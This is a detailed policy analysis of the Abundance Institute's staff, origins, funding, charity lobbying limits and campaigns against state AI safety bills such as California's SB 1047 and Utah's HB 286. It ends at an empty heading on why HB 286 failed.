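# The Abundance Institute's Funding and Its Campaign Against State AI Bills

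## The Abundance Institute and the dispute over state AI laws

The Abundance Institute is a technology policy nonprofit in Salt Lake City, Utah, that works mainly on artificial intelligence and energy. Its staff write policy papers and opinion articles, file comments with federal agencies and talk to legislators, nearly always in favor of lighter regulation. They oppose many state AI bills and want Congress to override state AI laws.

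The wording of the Abundance Institute's mission has shifted slightly. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*, a filing about AI models that anyone can download, wrote that the Institute creates "the policy and cultural environment where emerging technologies can develop and thrive". A year later, Chilson and Smith (2025), in *Comment on Request for Information*, wrote of technologies that "grow, thrive, and reach their full potential". The Institute put it more bluntly on its website in November 2024: "Fear is costing us our future." The website listed four lines of work, which were developing talent, supporting founders, making the public mood more optimistic, and shaping policy "before emerging technologies go mainstream". The last of these helps to explain the Institute's interest in state AI bills,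 since legislatures were writing rules for AI while the technology was still new to most people.

The Institute is a 501(c)(3), a tax-exempt charity that takes deductible gifts, may lobby only within limits and may not support or oppose candidates. Its page on the donation site Every.org, *Abundance Institute*, gives its federal tax number as 93-2592059, which helps distinguish it from several unrelated groups with similar names. The Abundance Network, founded by Misha Chellam and Zack Rosen, focuses on civic leaders and government, according to its *Our Mission* page. The charity database Cause IQ lists a separate tax number for the Inclusive Abundance Initiative. There are also several Abundance Foundations, and one of them had revenue of $8.49 million in 2023, according to ProPublica's *Abundance Foundation* page, a figure that could be mistaken for the Institute's. The Institute is also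 not an arm of the political movement around *Abundance*, the 2025 book by the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. When the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, surveyed that movement's ties to the AI industry, it mentioned the Institute only because an Institute staff member had co-written an article on energy.

### Staff and work

In November 2024, the Institute's website named eleven staff and twelve outside fellows. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership*, from 2025, put the team at twelve. Christopher Koopman is the founder and chief executive. Neil Chilson, a lawyer and computer scientist, runs AI policy, Taylor Barkley directs public policy, and Josh Smith leads on energy. Eli Dourado, formerly chief economist, has left and is now head of strategic investments at Astera, according to its *Eli Dourado* profile. The fellows were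 mostly professors. The website listed one of them, Matt Perault, at the University of North Carolina, and by February 2025 he was writing on AI policy for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in a paper that Chilson and Smith cite. A dozen people who also cover energy cannot follow most of the AI bills that fifty legislatures produce in a year, so the Institute has to choose where to focus.

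Energy is a large part of that effort. Dourado told City Journal (2024) that he understands abundance almost entirely as total factor productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. He said it grew about 2 percent a year from around 1920 to 1973, and a little over half a percent a year under President Biden. He attributes much of the slowdown to rules that keep people from building and testing things. Chilson and Smith apply the same thinking to electricity. The main Texas grid added 25 gigawatts of capacity from 2021 to 2023, while the next highest, PJM in the eastern United States, added 15. They credit the Texas practice of connecting new generators quickly and cutting their output when the grid is under strain, and they want federal regulators to aim to connect generators within a year everywhere. The Abundance Institute's LinkedIn page has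 posts on small nuclear reactors, federal land with permits cleared in advance, and solar panels for balconies. Its work on energy is connected to its work on AI because AI data centers need a great deal of power.

Nearly all of the Institute's published work on AI is policy argument, though in 2024 its staff were also building software tools with Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral. Chilson and Whitehair said the Institute chose the model because it was cheap and let the staff avoid relying on a single company whose policy positions might conflict with the Institute's.

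### When it began

People usually date the Institute from 2023, but its LinkedIn page gives 2024, and the date depends on what counts as its beginning. It had launched publicly by March 27, 2024, when Chilson and Whitehair filed their comment under its name. By then it was developing tools, and a colleague's policy paper was due that year. In December 2024, the City Journal host still called it "a new think tank".

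Both the Institute's incorporation and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) ruling that made it a charity may have come earlier, but neither date is established. The state incorporation papers would show the first date, and the IRS's master file of exempt organizations, which includes ruling dates, would show the second. The Institute's Form 990, the yearly public return of a US nonprofit, also lists the year of formation.

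The Institute's future staff were already working on AI in 2023, but at the Center for Growth and Opportunity. The center's *News* list for that period includes Chilson's arrival and commentary with headlines such as "Pausing AI development would be a mistake". That earlier work may be where the 2023 date comes from, but 2024 is the safer date for the Institute's start as a public body.

### Origins at Utah State University

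The Center for Growth and Opportunity is a research center at Utah State University in Logan that Charles Koch's foundation helped fund. Koopman came to it from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University in Virginia, where he had directed the technology policy program. He moved to Utah in 2018, when the Center for Growth and Opportunity was about a year old, and rose from senior director of strategy and research to executive director, according to its *Christopher Koopman* profile. In the center's announcement of his hiring, he said that "policymakers in cities and states are taking the lead" in finding the policies the whole country needs. He was speaking of policy in general, but the remark contrasts with the Institute's later case against state AI laws.

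Dourado had also directed the Mercatus technology program, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Eli Dourado* biography. He then worked for a company developing supersonic aircraft before joining the Utah State center as a senior research fellow. Smith was the center's immigration policy director. Chilson joined the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, in 2014 and became its acting chief technologist. After that he worked at Stand Together, the philanthropic network that Koch founded, before moving to the center, according to his biography for a 2025 congressional hearing, *About Neil* (2025). Aspen Digital's *Neil Chilson* profile describes him as a founding member of the Institute.

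At least four of the eleven people on the 2024 staff list came from the center: the chief executive, head of AI policy, chief economist and energy lead. According to the University of Utah, Koopman said he moved because he had grown tired of observing problems and wanted to fix them, which suggests a turn from research toward advocacy. The documented link between the two organizations is this movement of staff. Their tax filings would have to be checked to see whether money moved too.

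### The University of Utah partnership

In 2025 the University of Utah, in Salt Lake City, became the second university with ties to the Institute when it announced "a unique affiliation" to work on policy for new technologies, starting with AI and energy. The university contributes credibility and access to researchers who have run into regulatory obstacles. The Institute provides policy knowledge and helps shape the rules around their research. According to KSL's local news report *University of Utah partners with Abundance Institute*, university president Taylor Randall said the partnership would bring together "inventors, regulators, legislators and investors".

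Neither account mentions a payment between the Institute and the university, and it is unclear whether there was one. The affiliation agreement would settle this, and anyone can request it under Utah's public records law because the university is a public body. A grant from the Institute to the university should also appear in Schedule I of the Institute's Form 990, which lists grants to US organizations, while a payment from the university to the Institute would be in the university's accounts.

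### State AI laws and federal preemption

States began to regulate AI largely because Congress did not. As late as September 2026, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) found that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterm elections was a weak one on electricity costs. Meanwhile, 38 states passed about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* (2025). These measures vary widely. A state AI safety bill requires developers of the most capable models to reduce the risk of severe harm. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies their main elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. An automated decision bill covers software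 that decides matters such as hiring or credit, however capable the underlying model is. A company that sells a simple program for ranking job applicants could therefore be subject to an automated decision law but not a safety law.

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Under the US Constitution, valid federal law prevails where the two conflict, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes AI preemption as Congress replacing state laws with national standards, and a June 2026 draft bill discussed by WLF (2026) would create such a framework. But Congress can also preempt state laws without setting a national standard. According to LawAI, a legal research group, the moratorium that the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in 2025 would have removed nearly all state rules aimed at AI and put nothing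 in their place. The House version covered both AI models and automated decision systems, according to an opinion article at Fox News, so it would have reached both kinds of bill.

### The case for and against state regulation

Chilson and Whitehair regard an AI model as a general-purpose tool whose risk depends mainly on how someone uses it. They want the law to address concrete harms after they occur, whatever kind of model was involved. Chilson and Smith add that developers cannot control what other companies build on their models, and that liability for those products would push developers to restrict useful features and would burden small and open-source firms most. Both filings carry a notice that the views are the authors' own, but Chilson runs the Institute's AI policy, so it is fair to read them as its position.

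The Institute objects to state laws in particular because AI products cross state lines. In *Strangling AI, One State at a Time* (Nicastro, 2025), Chilson said that state experiments are fine while they stay contained, but "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". He and Smith counted more than 700 state AI bills by the end of February 2025 and warned that conflicting rules could give China the lead. Barkley concludes that even imperfect preemption is "far better" than fragmentation. The principle of regulating uses is a weaker argument against automated decision bills, because those bills already regulate a use. Against them, the Institute has to rely on the burden of conflicting rules and its preference for acting after harm instead of before.

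*Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) opposes preemption on the grounds that companies would still have influence in Washington, while citizens could no longer turn to their state representatives for protection. Alvarez (2025) also argued against preemption in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, written for the progressive Center for American Progress. Opposition extends beyond progressives. The Fox News article defended state safeguards as common sense, and Barkley himself acknowledges that state officials were united against preemption. While Congress is stalled, removing state rules would leave many uses of AI covered only by general law, such as that on fraud or discrimination.

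The patchwork of state AI laws is also smaller than the number of bills implies. The Cato Institute, which is wary of state regulation, counts over 1,000 bills considered and more than 160 laws passed, and some of those laws only order a study. The three state safety laws have the same main elements, so a developer that has prepared for one has presumably done much of the work for the others. That could change if more states pass laws that depart from this pattern. Waiting for harm before regulating is hardest to defend for safety bills, because they address accidents or misuse so severe that no later penalty could make up for the damage.

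## Donors, budget and lobbying limits

It is unclear who funds the Abundance Institute, and figures are available for only one year of its finances. But the law on lobbying by charities gives a rough idea of how much the Institute could spend on persuading legislators.

### Revenue and assets

The available figures are for 2024. Civic Intelligence's *Utah Nonprofit Organizations*, a directory drawn from tax filings, lists an Abundance Institute with revenue of $7,096,663 and assets of $1,532,853. The entry has no tax number, so it can be matched only by name and state, and it gives the address as North Logan, not Salt Lake City. But this is very probably the same organization, because North Logan is next to Logan, where several of the Institute's staff used to work at Utah State University.

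The Institute's expenses, top salaries and lobbying costs for 2024 have not been established, nor have any figures for 2023 or 2025. The full Forms 990 would contain all of them. The directory has only one filing for the Institute. The first return may have covered a period starting in 2023, the Institute may have taken in so little in 2023 that it only had to send the IRS a short electronic notice, or the directory may be incomplete. If the Institute's tax year is the calendar year, its 2025 return should exist by now, because the deadline even with an extension was in November 2026. US charities must provide copies of their three latest returns to anyone who asks.

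The two figures for 2024 suggest that the Institute spent at least about $5.6 million that year. It ended the year with $1.5 million in assets, so it cannot have saved more than that unless it began the year in debt. The spending comes to about $500,000 for each of its eleven staff, which is a lot, and a good share presumably went to things other than salaries, such as fellows, events, contractors or grants. The return's breakdown of expenses would show which.

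Nonprofits often count a multi-year pledge as revenue in the year the donor makes it, which can make that year's revenue look unusually high. Unpaid pledges also appear as assets, however, and the Institute's assets were low enough that at most $1.5 million of its revenue can have been unpaid pledges. At its rate of spending, those assets would have lasted about three months, so it depends on donors who keep giving.

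### Why its donors are hard to identify

Charities report their large donors to the IRS in Schedule B of Form 990, but most can withhold the names from the public. Stand Together Trust's *2024 Form 990 Public Disclosure Copy* (2025) omits both the donors and the dollar amounts from Schedule B, and each page of the schedule carries the notice "not subject to public disclosure".

Even the IRS may not get a full list of the Institute's donors. Schedule B normally covers everyone who gave $5,000 or more in a year, but a charity with broad public support, or one in its first five years, can often limit the list to donors who gave at least 2 percent of its contributions. If nearly all of the Institute's 2024 revenue came from gifts, that threshold would be about $142,000. Schedule A, another part of the return, usually includes a percentage that gives a rough idea of how far a charity relies on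 a few large donors, but a charity in its first five tax years ticks a box instead of calculating it.

Another way to identify the Institute's donors is to search the tax returns of grantmaking organizations. Charities list their grants in Schedule I, and private foundations must list theirs too. But individuals and companies do not publish their tax returns, so an AI company or a wealthy investor could give the Institute $1 million directly without the gift appearing in any public return. This matters because people are likely to suspect that AI companies fund a group that opposes AI regulation. No gift from an AI company to the Institute is documented, but public tax records would not show a direct gift.

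Intermediaries make donations even harder to trace. Donors Trust, a Virginia charity that supports free-market and conservative causes, mainly runs donor-advised funds, in which people give money to Donors Trust and then recommend where it should go. Its tax return lists the recipients but not the people behind each grant. According to Donors Trust's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, it also runs a program for new organizations still waiting for tax-exempt status, which made $626,012 in grants that year. When a donor funds a new group through another charity in this way, the donor's own return may name only that charity. Nothing indicates that the Institute used such an arrangement, but if it did, its earliest funding could be hard to trace.

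In *Unlocking an abundant future*, its fundraising appeal on Every.org, the Abundance Institute credits "the support of optimistic people like you" but names no donors. It tells people that their money will support work for startups, entrepreneurs, innovators and policymakers, and does not mention state AI bills.

### Possible funders

None of the funders below has a documented grant to the Institute, but they are worth checking because they fund similar groups or have ties to the Institute's staff.

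Stand Together Trust is the most obvious possible donor. The trust says Charles Koch founded it, and Chilson once worked for the wider Stand Together network. It is also large enough to support many groups of the Institute's size. Civic Intelligence's *The Seminar Network Inc*, which uses the trust's legal name, puts its grants at about $132 million in 2024. But the data lists nearly all of that money on a single line, with the recipient given as "See Attached" and the purpose as "Various". A search for the Institute in a grants database would therefore find nothing from the trust, whether or not it gave any money. The list attached to the trust's 2024 return would show whether it funded the Institute that year, and its 2023 and 2025 returns would show the same for those years.

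The Charles Koch Foundation has a clearer link to the Institute's origins. According to Grantable's *Utah State University*, a funding profile based on tax filings, the foundation gave the university $5 million in two grants in 2023 and 2024. It was the largest of the 138 funders in the profile and gave about a fifth of their $24.9 million total. The profile does not show how much of the foundation's money, if any, went to the Center for Growth and Opportunity, which the foundation had helped fund. The grant purposes listed in the foundation's tax returns might show this, and the university's gift agreements should.

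Koch money for the center would not be evidence of Koch money for the Institute, because the center is part of a university and the Institute is a separate charity. A funder that liked the center's work might well have supported its former staff at the Institute, but it might also have kept supporting the center. The foundation's returns from 2023 onward would show whether it gave to the Institute. A December 2025 article on the Koch network and AI in DeSmog, a news site that covers opposition to climate policy, does not mention the Institute.

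The Institute would also fit the pattern of giving at Donors Trust, which paid out about $284 million in grants in 2024. For general operations alone, Donors Trust gave $4,987,225 to the Reason Foundation, $1,163,125 to the Cato Institute and $109,500 to the Mercatus Center, where Koopman and Dourado once worked. It also gave $70,000 to the Sutherland Institute, another policy group in Salt Lake City. The Abundance Institute is not among the first 255 grants in the return, but this is weak evidence that it received nothing. The list is not alphabetical and seems to put older organizations first, so a group as new as the Institute would probably be near the end. The rest of the list would show whether the Institute received a grant in 2024, and the 2023 return would show any grant it received in its earliest period.

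Donors Trust requires grant recipients to agree not to use the money for lobbying or political activity. The Institute could use a Donors Trust grant to study a state AI bill, but not to write to state senators asking them to vote against it.

### The Revolving Door Project's report

The Revolving Door Project published a report on the abundance movement and its known funders in September 2025, on the day that year's Abundance conference opened in Washington. Its announcement of the report, *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), does not name the Institute. In the announcement, the researcher Henry Burke says that most supporters of abundance do not mind appearing alongside organizations funded by technology magnates, the oil industry and Trump's backers. His claim is about the broad movement and does not show who funded the Utah-based Institute.

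The Revolving Door Project also openly opposes the movement. In its newsletter *All About Abundance* (2025), published the same day, Dylan Gyauch-Lewis writes that the group has criticized the approach for years and sees it as a way to weaken progressives, organized labor and environmentalists. The newsletter does not mention the Institute either.

The Revolving Door Project's stance does not make its findings wrong, but its claims about money need checking against the original records. Its newsletter now carries a correction to one such claim. An earlier version said that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had granted $100,000 to Swedish neo-Nazis. The institute denied paying any money but acknowledged sending a letter of intent to a pro-Nazi publication, and the Revolving Door Project changed the wording. If the full report lists a funder for the Abundance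 Institute, the funder's own tax return should confirm it.

### How much a charity can lobby

A 501(c)(3) can lobby within limits, which are measured in one of two ways. Under the default rule, lobbying cannot be a "substantial part" of the charity's activities. The law sets no number, so a charity can't be sure how much lobbying is allowed. A charity can instead choose the limits in section 501(h) of the tax code by filing a short form with the IRS. It then has a set allowance based on its exempt-purpose spending, which is roughly what it spends on its charitable work, including most overheads.

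The allowance is 20 percent of the first $500,000 of that spending, 15 percent of the next $500,000, 10 percent of the next $500,000 and 5 percent of the rest, up to a maximum of $1 million. A hypothetical charity that spends $4 million a year would have an allowance of $350,000, the sum of $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $125,000.

| Exempt-purpose spending | Rate | Lobbying allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
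| First $500,000 | 20% | $100,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 15% | $75,000 |
| Next $500,000 | 10% | $50,000 |
| Remaining $2,500,000 | 5% | $125,000 |
| **Total: $4,000,000** | | **$350,000** |

The charity can spend up to $350,000 on lobbying. All of it can go to direct lobbying, which means urging legislators or their staff to take a position on specific legislation. Up to a quarter, or $87,500, can instead go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to press legislators on specific legislation.

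These sums are small compared with an advertising budget, but direct lobbying is cheap because it is mostly letters, calls and meetings. The main cost is staff time. If an experienced policy analyst costs $175,000 a year including benefits and overheads, $350,000 pays for two of them to lobby full time for a year.

If the Abundance Institute had chosen the 501(h) limits and spent all of its 2024 revenue on exempt purposes, it could have spent up to about $505,000 on lobbying, including up to about $126,000 on grassroots lobbying. Its actual lobbying spending may have been far lower.

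It is unclear whether the Institute chose these limits. Form 990 covers lobbying and the 501(h) choice in a single yes-or-no question, so a "yes" would not show whether the Institute had made that choice. Schedule C, the part of the return that covers lobbying, would show this, because charities that have chosen the limits fill in a different section from those that have not.

### What does not count as lobbying

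Much of what a policy group does to influence a bill falls outside the 501(h) definition of lobbying. Research does not count if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions, even when the author takes a side on the bill. Testimony does not count if a legislative committee asked for it in writing and the whole committee can see it, though testimony that a group volunteers can count. Comments to federal agencies about regulations are not lobbying either, because an agency rule is not legislation. The two filings by Chilson and his colleagues would therefore normally be exempt.

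Opinion articles are also often exempt. A message to the public generally counts as grassroots lobbying only if it refers to specific legislation, takes a view on it and encourages people to act, for example by giving them a senator's phone number. An article arguing that a state AI safety bill would ruin small developers usually meets only the first two conditions.

Suppose an analyst spends three months studying a state bill, testifies at a committee's written request and publishes two articles criticizing the bill. The analyst then spends a day writing to every senator to ask for a "no" vote. The charity might properly report only that last day as lobbying, although the earlier work may have had more effect.

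No tax return can show the Institute's total spending against state AI bills. Schedule C would leave out most of the research and commentary, and it does not require charities to break down their lobbying costs by state or bill. The Institute could therefore report a low figure even if its campaign were large. Its internal budgets and staff time records could be used to make a better estimate, but it does not have to publish them.

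### Compared with the AI industry's campaign

The Institute is small compared with the political groups that the AI industry has funded. Build American AI, an advocacy group linked to the political committee Leading the Future, reportedly planned to spend $10 million on a campaign for federal preemption. That is about 40 percent more than the Institute's entire 2024 revenue, which also had to pay for its energy program and other work. It is about 20 times the most that the Institute could have spent on lobbying from that revenue under the 501(h) limits. Leading the Future reportedly started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, including money from technology investors and executives.

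The three organizations also work under different rules. Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), a tax-exempt advocacy group that can lobby without limit and need not name its donors publicly. Leading the Future is a super PAC, which must disclose its donors but can spend unlimited amounts for or against candidates if it does not coordinate with their campaigns. The Institute, as a charity, cannot support or oppose candidates. A charity can have a related 501(c)(4) that does lobbying beyond the charity's own limits, and Schedule R of the Institute's Form 990 would show whether it has one.

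## Letters, testimony and campaigns on state bills

The Institute's tax returns would not break down its lobbying by state, so the evidence of its work in the states comes from letters, testimony, slides and interviews. These records show fairly clearly which bills its staff opposed or supported. It is much harder to establish whether the staff influenced what any legislator or governor did.

### California's SB 1047

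SB 1047 was a state AI safety bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. The final version mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules.

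In June 2024, Chilson and Barkley signed a coalition letter that asked Wiener and the legislature to make major changes to the bill or withdraw it. Most of the other eight signers worked for free-market or technology policy groups, including the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the International Center for Law & Economics.

The signers' first objection was that developers would have to guarantee, before training began, that nobody could misuse their models. This overstated what the bill required. The June text exempted developers from most duties if they could give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not have hazardous capabilities. This test was demanding but fell short of a guarantee, and a developer that failed it could still train the model under the bill's safety rules. The final version dropped the exemption and required reasonable care.

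The signers also warned of criminal liability for things outside a developer's control. The June text did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury, but the crime would have been lying to the state. Amendments in August removed that provision and dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed state office whose fees the signers had called a burden. Developers would still have had to pay for yearly outside audits, but only if they had spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million modifying one that the bill already covered.

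Two of the objections were stronger. The signers pointed out that computing gets cheaper, so a competitor could build an equally capable model a few months later for less than the bill's cost threshold and escape the law. They also feared that the bill would gradually end open-source AI near the frontier. The final version limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled and made anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model responsible for the result. But a developer who released a model for anyone to download would still have had to take reasonable care against its misuse, which is harder when the developer can't recall it.

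Wiener argued that the large AI companies had already promised to test for severe risks, but that nobody could enforce a voluntary promise. The blogger thezvi similarly wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's main effect would be to make a company spending $100 million on a model publish safety protocols of its own choosing and follow them. When Wiener announced the August amendments, he said they addressed the core concerns of the AI developer Anthropic and many others in the industry. They also met some of the coalition's objections, but there is no record that its letter prompted them.

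After the legislature passed the bill, five of the Institute's roughly eleven staff signed *Open Letter*, a petition asking Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it. The 228 signatories included the AI researcher Yann LeCun and partners at Andreessen Horowitz. In a separate message, Chilson argued that companies would have to guess what courts would consider reasonable care, and that the safest guess would be to copy everyone else. He said this would produce a "monoculture" in which nobody tried new safety methods. This is a better argument than the June claim about guarantees, since courts do look at what is customary in an industry. But they can also find that a whole industry has been careless, so copying competitors would not have been a complete defense.

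### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). That is close to the Institute's view that the law should focus on how people use AI. But Newsom also wrote that the state should adopt "proactive guardrails", while the Institute prefers that government act after harm occurs. He signed 17 other bills regulating AI that month, according to the newsletter From the New World, so he did not oppose state AI laws in general.

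The Institute was also one of many opponents, most of them better known. Google, Meta and OpenAI had objected to the bill. From the New World, whose author ran another group opposed to the bill, lists Nancy Pelosi, Democrats on the House science committee and the California Republican Jay Obernolte among the bill's critics. The state's main business lobby, CalChamber, thanked Newsom for the veto. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, called the veto a lost chance to put guardrails on AI development in its statement *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

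Newsom's veto message does not mention the Institute, and no official is known to have cited it as a reason for opposing the bill. The governor's correspondence file would be the best place to check whether the Institute's arguments reached him. The legislature's committee analyses would show whether any lawmaker's staff used them earlier.

### Later bills in California

CalMatters, a California news organization, runs Digital Democracy, a database of positions on state bills. Its entry for the Abundance Institute shows opposition to SB 813, AB 1018 and SB 420. SB 813 concerned private organizations that would verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1018 concerned automated decisions. The Institute's reasons for opposing each bill are not documented.

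The database lists the party represented as "Self" in all three cases. On an organization's page, this may mean that the Institute spoke for itself, but it could also mean that a staff member spoke personally. Committee recordings and the lists of opponents in committee analyses would show which is correct.

The entry for SB 420 has a title about property tax and detention facilities. In 2025, SB 420 was Senator Steve Padilla's bill on automated decisions, which is almost certainly the bill the Institute opposed. California legislators sometimes replace the whole text of a bill and keep its number, so the title could be a mistake or could come from a later version. The bill's history on the legislature's website would show which. None of the three bills became law in 2025, and the same website would show what happened to them in 2026.

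The entry does not list SB 1047, even though two of the Institute's staff wrote to the legislature about it. The absence of SB 53, the AI safety bill that Newsom signed in 2025, is therefore weak evidence that the Institute stayed out of the debate over that bill. The Institute criticized SB 53 afterward in *AI* (Barkley, 2025), a November 2025 slide presentation to a Montana legislative committee that put it on a list of state policies "not to follow".

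### New York, Illinois and Colorado

Chilson signed a letter against New York's RAISE Act, another state AI safety bill. The letter appears in R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The other eight signers were organizations, mostly technology trade associations. An asterisk next to the Institute's name suggests that Chilson signed for himself and listed his job only for identification. The signers wanted New York to encourage good industry practice, support safety research and enforce existing laws against misuse.

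The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul later proposed replacing its text with language almost identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She then signed a version of the act. Opponents had won changes, but the Institute would have preferred no such law, and Barkley had just told Montana legislators not to copy SB 53.

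Other opponents had also spent far more visibly. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 against AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. Leading the Future ran an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, while Hochul was deciding on the bill. If outside pressure influenced her, it more likely came from these campaigns than from one signature on a letter.

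The Institute has no documented position on Illinois SB 315, which became the third state AI safety law. Illinois lets people register support for or opposition to a bill by filing witness slips, and the slips for SB 315 would show whether the Institute filed one.

Colorado's 2024 AI law mainly concerns automated decisions. Barkley's slides list it with SB 53, the RAISE Act, New York City's law on hiring software, and the bans on AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois. This establishes the Institute's view of the Colorado law, but there is no documented letter or testimony from the Institute in Colorado.

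### Right-to-compute bills

The Institute also promotes state bills. Its main cause has been the "right to compute", a legal right that bars the government from restricting the ownership or use of computing equipment without a very strong reason. Montana passed the first such law, SB 212, in April 2025. State Policy Network's *Right to Compute Explained* credits the Frontier Institute, a free-market group in Montana. Barkley published an article supporting the bill in March 2025, after it had passed the state Senate unanimously. The Institute helped publicize the right to compute, but there is no sign that the idea started there.

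In Abundance Institute's *Support for H.B. 392* (2025), a letter addressed to an Ohio House committee, Barkley asked legislators to amend the bill to use Montana's definition of a "compelling governmental interest". He worried that a looser definition would let regulators restrict computing "in the name of safety or convenience". The file name marks the letter as a draft, so confirming that he submitted it would require the committee's records.

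Bryce Chinault, the Institute's director of state government affairs, supported a similar bill in New Hampshire. He said in *Testimony in Support of HB 1124* that the bill would prevent the state from banning lawful computing solely because of its scale or energy use. He also suggested adding a procedure for people to challenge violations, in nearly the same words as the Ohio letter. Reusing text lets a small organization comment on bills in several states with little extra work. The New Hampshire legislature's docket would show what happened to HB 1124 and whether its sponsors adopted the suggestion.

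These bills matter for AI safety because safety laws often define the models they cover by computing power. A developer might argue that such a law violates its right to compute. The argument could easily fail, since the existing safety laws mostly require plans and reports and do not limit computing. A later legislature can also change or override a right created by ordinary statute. New Hampshire's separate proposal would put the right in the state constitution, where it would be much harder to undo.

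### Utah before 2026

Governor Spencer Cox appointed Koopman, the Institute's chief executive, to Utah's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission in June 2021, before the Institute existed. At the time, Koopman ran the Center for Growth and Opportunity. *USU data law expert named to state privacy commission* (Schill, 2021) lists him as one of 12 members, and the Center gives his term as four years. Legislators renamed the commission the Utah Privacy Commission in 2024.

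The seat probably gave Koopman useful contacts but no power over AI companies. According to the Utah Privacy Commission's *Meet the Commission*, the commission writes privacy guidelines for government agencies and reviews the technology they use. Unless Cox reappointed him, his four-year term would have ended in 2025, before Utah's dispute over AI safety legislation. The commission's minutes would show whether he stayed on.

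Utah's main AI law, SB 149, fits the Institute's philosophy well. It created a state AI office and a "learning laboratory" in which companies can test products under agreements that reduce their regulatory risk. ALEC, which writes model bills for state legislators, later based one on SB 149. In his slides, Barkley recommends both SB 149 and a 2025 Utah law on mental health chatbots, so the Institute accepts some state rules on particular uses of AI.

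But the Institute probably had little influence on SB 149. Senator Kirk Cullimore and Representative Jefferson Moss had assembled a task force on AI by June 2023, according to TechBuzz News (2024), and the bill became law on March 13, 2024. The Institute's first known public filing came two weeks later. Its future staff could have advised the task force while they worked at Utah State University, and the task force's membership and meeting records would show whether they did.

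### Utah's HB 286

In January 2026, Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google employee, introduced HB 286, a state AI safety bill. It would have required developers of frontier models to publish safety and child protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments, and to report safety incidents to the state AI office. It would also have protected whistleblowers and set fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

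Kevin Frazier, a senior fellow at the Institute, criticized HB 286 and Fiefia's separate bill on chatbots in an interview with Deseret News (2026). He said that AI companies already respond quickly to market pressure, and that the bills treated AI as the cause of deeper mental health problems among young people. He also thought the bills could violate the First Amendment by controlling the information people get from AI. That concern applies much more to the chatbot bill, which restricted what chatbots could tell minors, than to HB 286, which mainly required companies to disclose information.

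Koopman joined the debate in March, comparing AI with television and streaming, where regulators leave choices to families, in Deseret News' *Trump White House pressures Utah lawmakers to back off AI transparency law* (2026). "Parents are going to have to be the bad guy," he said. Jennie DeSerio, whose son died by suicide after TikTok showed him videos about it, replied that bills like HB 286 do not replace parents and only require transparency from some of the world's largest companies. Her reply seems right about this bill, because a parent cannot learn what risks a developer has found in its own tests.

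Neither man's remarks amount to a formal Institute position on HB 286. The recording of the bill's committee hearing would show whether anyone from the Institute testified, and Utah's lobbyist register would show whether the Institute had a lobbyist in the state.

### The campaign for HB 286

The organized campaign for the bill is better documented. The Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy* reports that Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, two nonprofits that support AI safety laws, commissioned a poll in which more than 90 percent of Utah voters supported every part of HB 286. Encode then paid for mass text messages that used the results, urged people to press their representatives to support the bill, and blamed the opposition on "an unelected White House bureaucrat". The article also reports that Encode gave Fiefia's campaign $10,000 on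 January 14, days before he introduced the bill. The Secure AI Project hired a former Republican speaker of the Utah House as a lobbyist.

The article presents all this as left-wing influence on a Republican state, citing Encode's funding from foundations linked to Democratic donors. Encode says it is nonpartisan and works with both parties. The timing of the $10,000 gift makes it fair to ask whether the money produced the bill, but it does not show that it did, since groups often give to politicians who already agree with them.

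The two groups also worked in other Republican states. They spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), and ran a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety. The Secure AI Project does not publicly disclose its donors, so money is hard to trace on both sides of the debate.

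Supporters of the bill paid for the poll, so its results warrant some caution. In a separate survey by the Sutherland Institute, 80 percent of Utah voters said parents were primarily responsible for monitoring a child's use of AI, which seems to support Koopman's view. But 87 percent in the same survey wanted some or heavy regulation of AI businesses, so evidently many voters held both views.

### Why HB 286 failed

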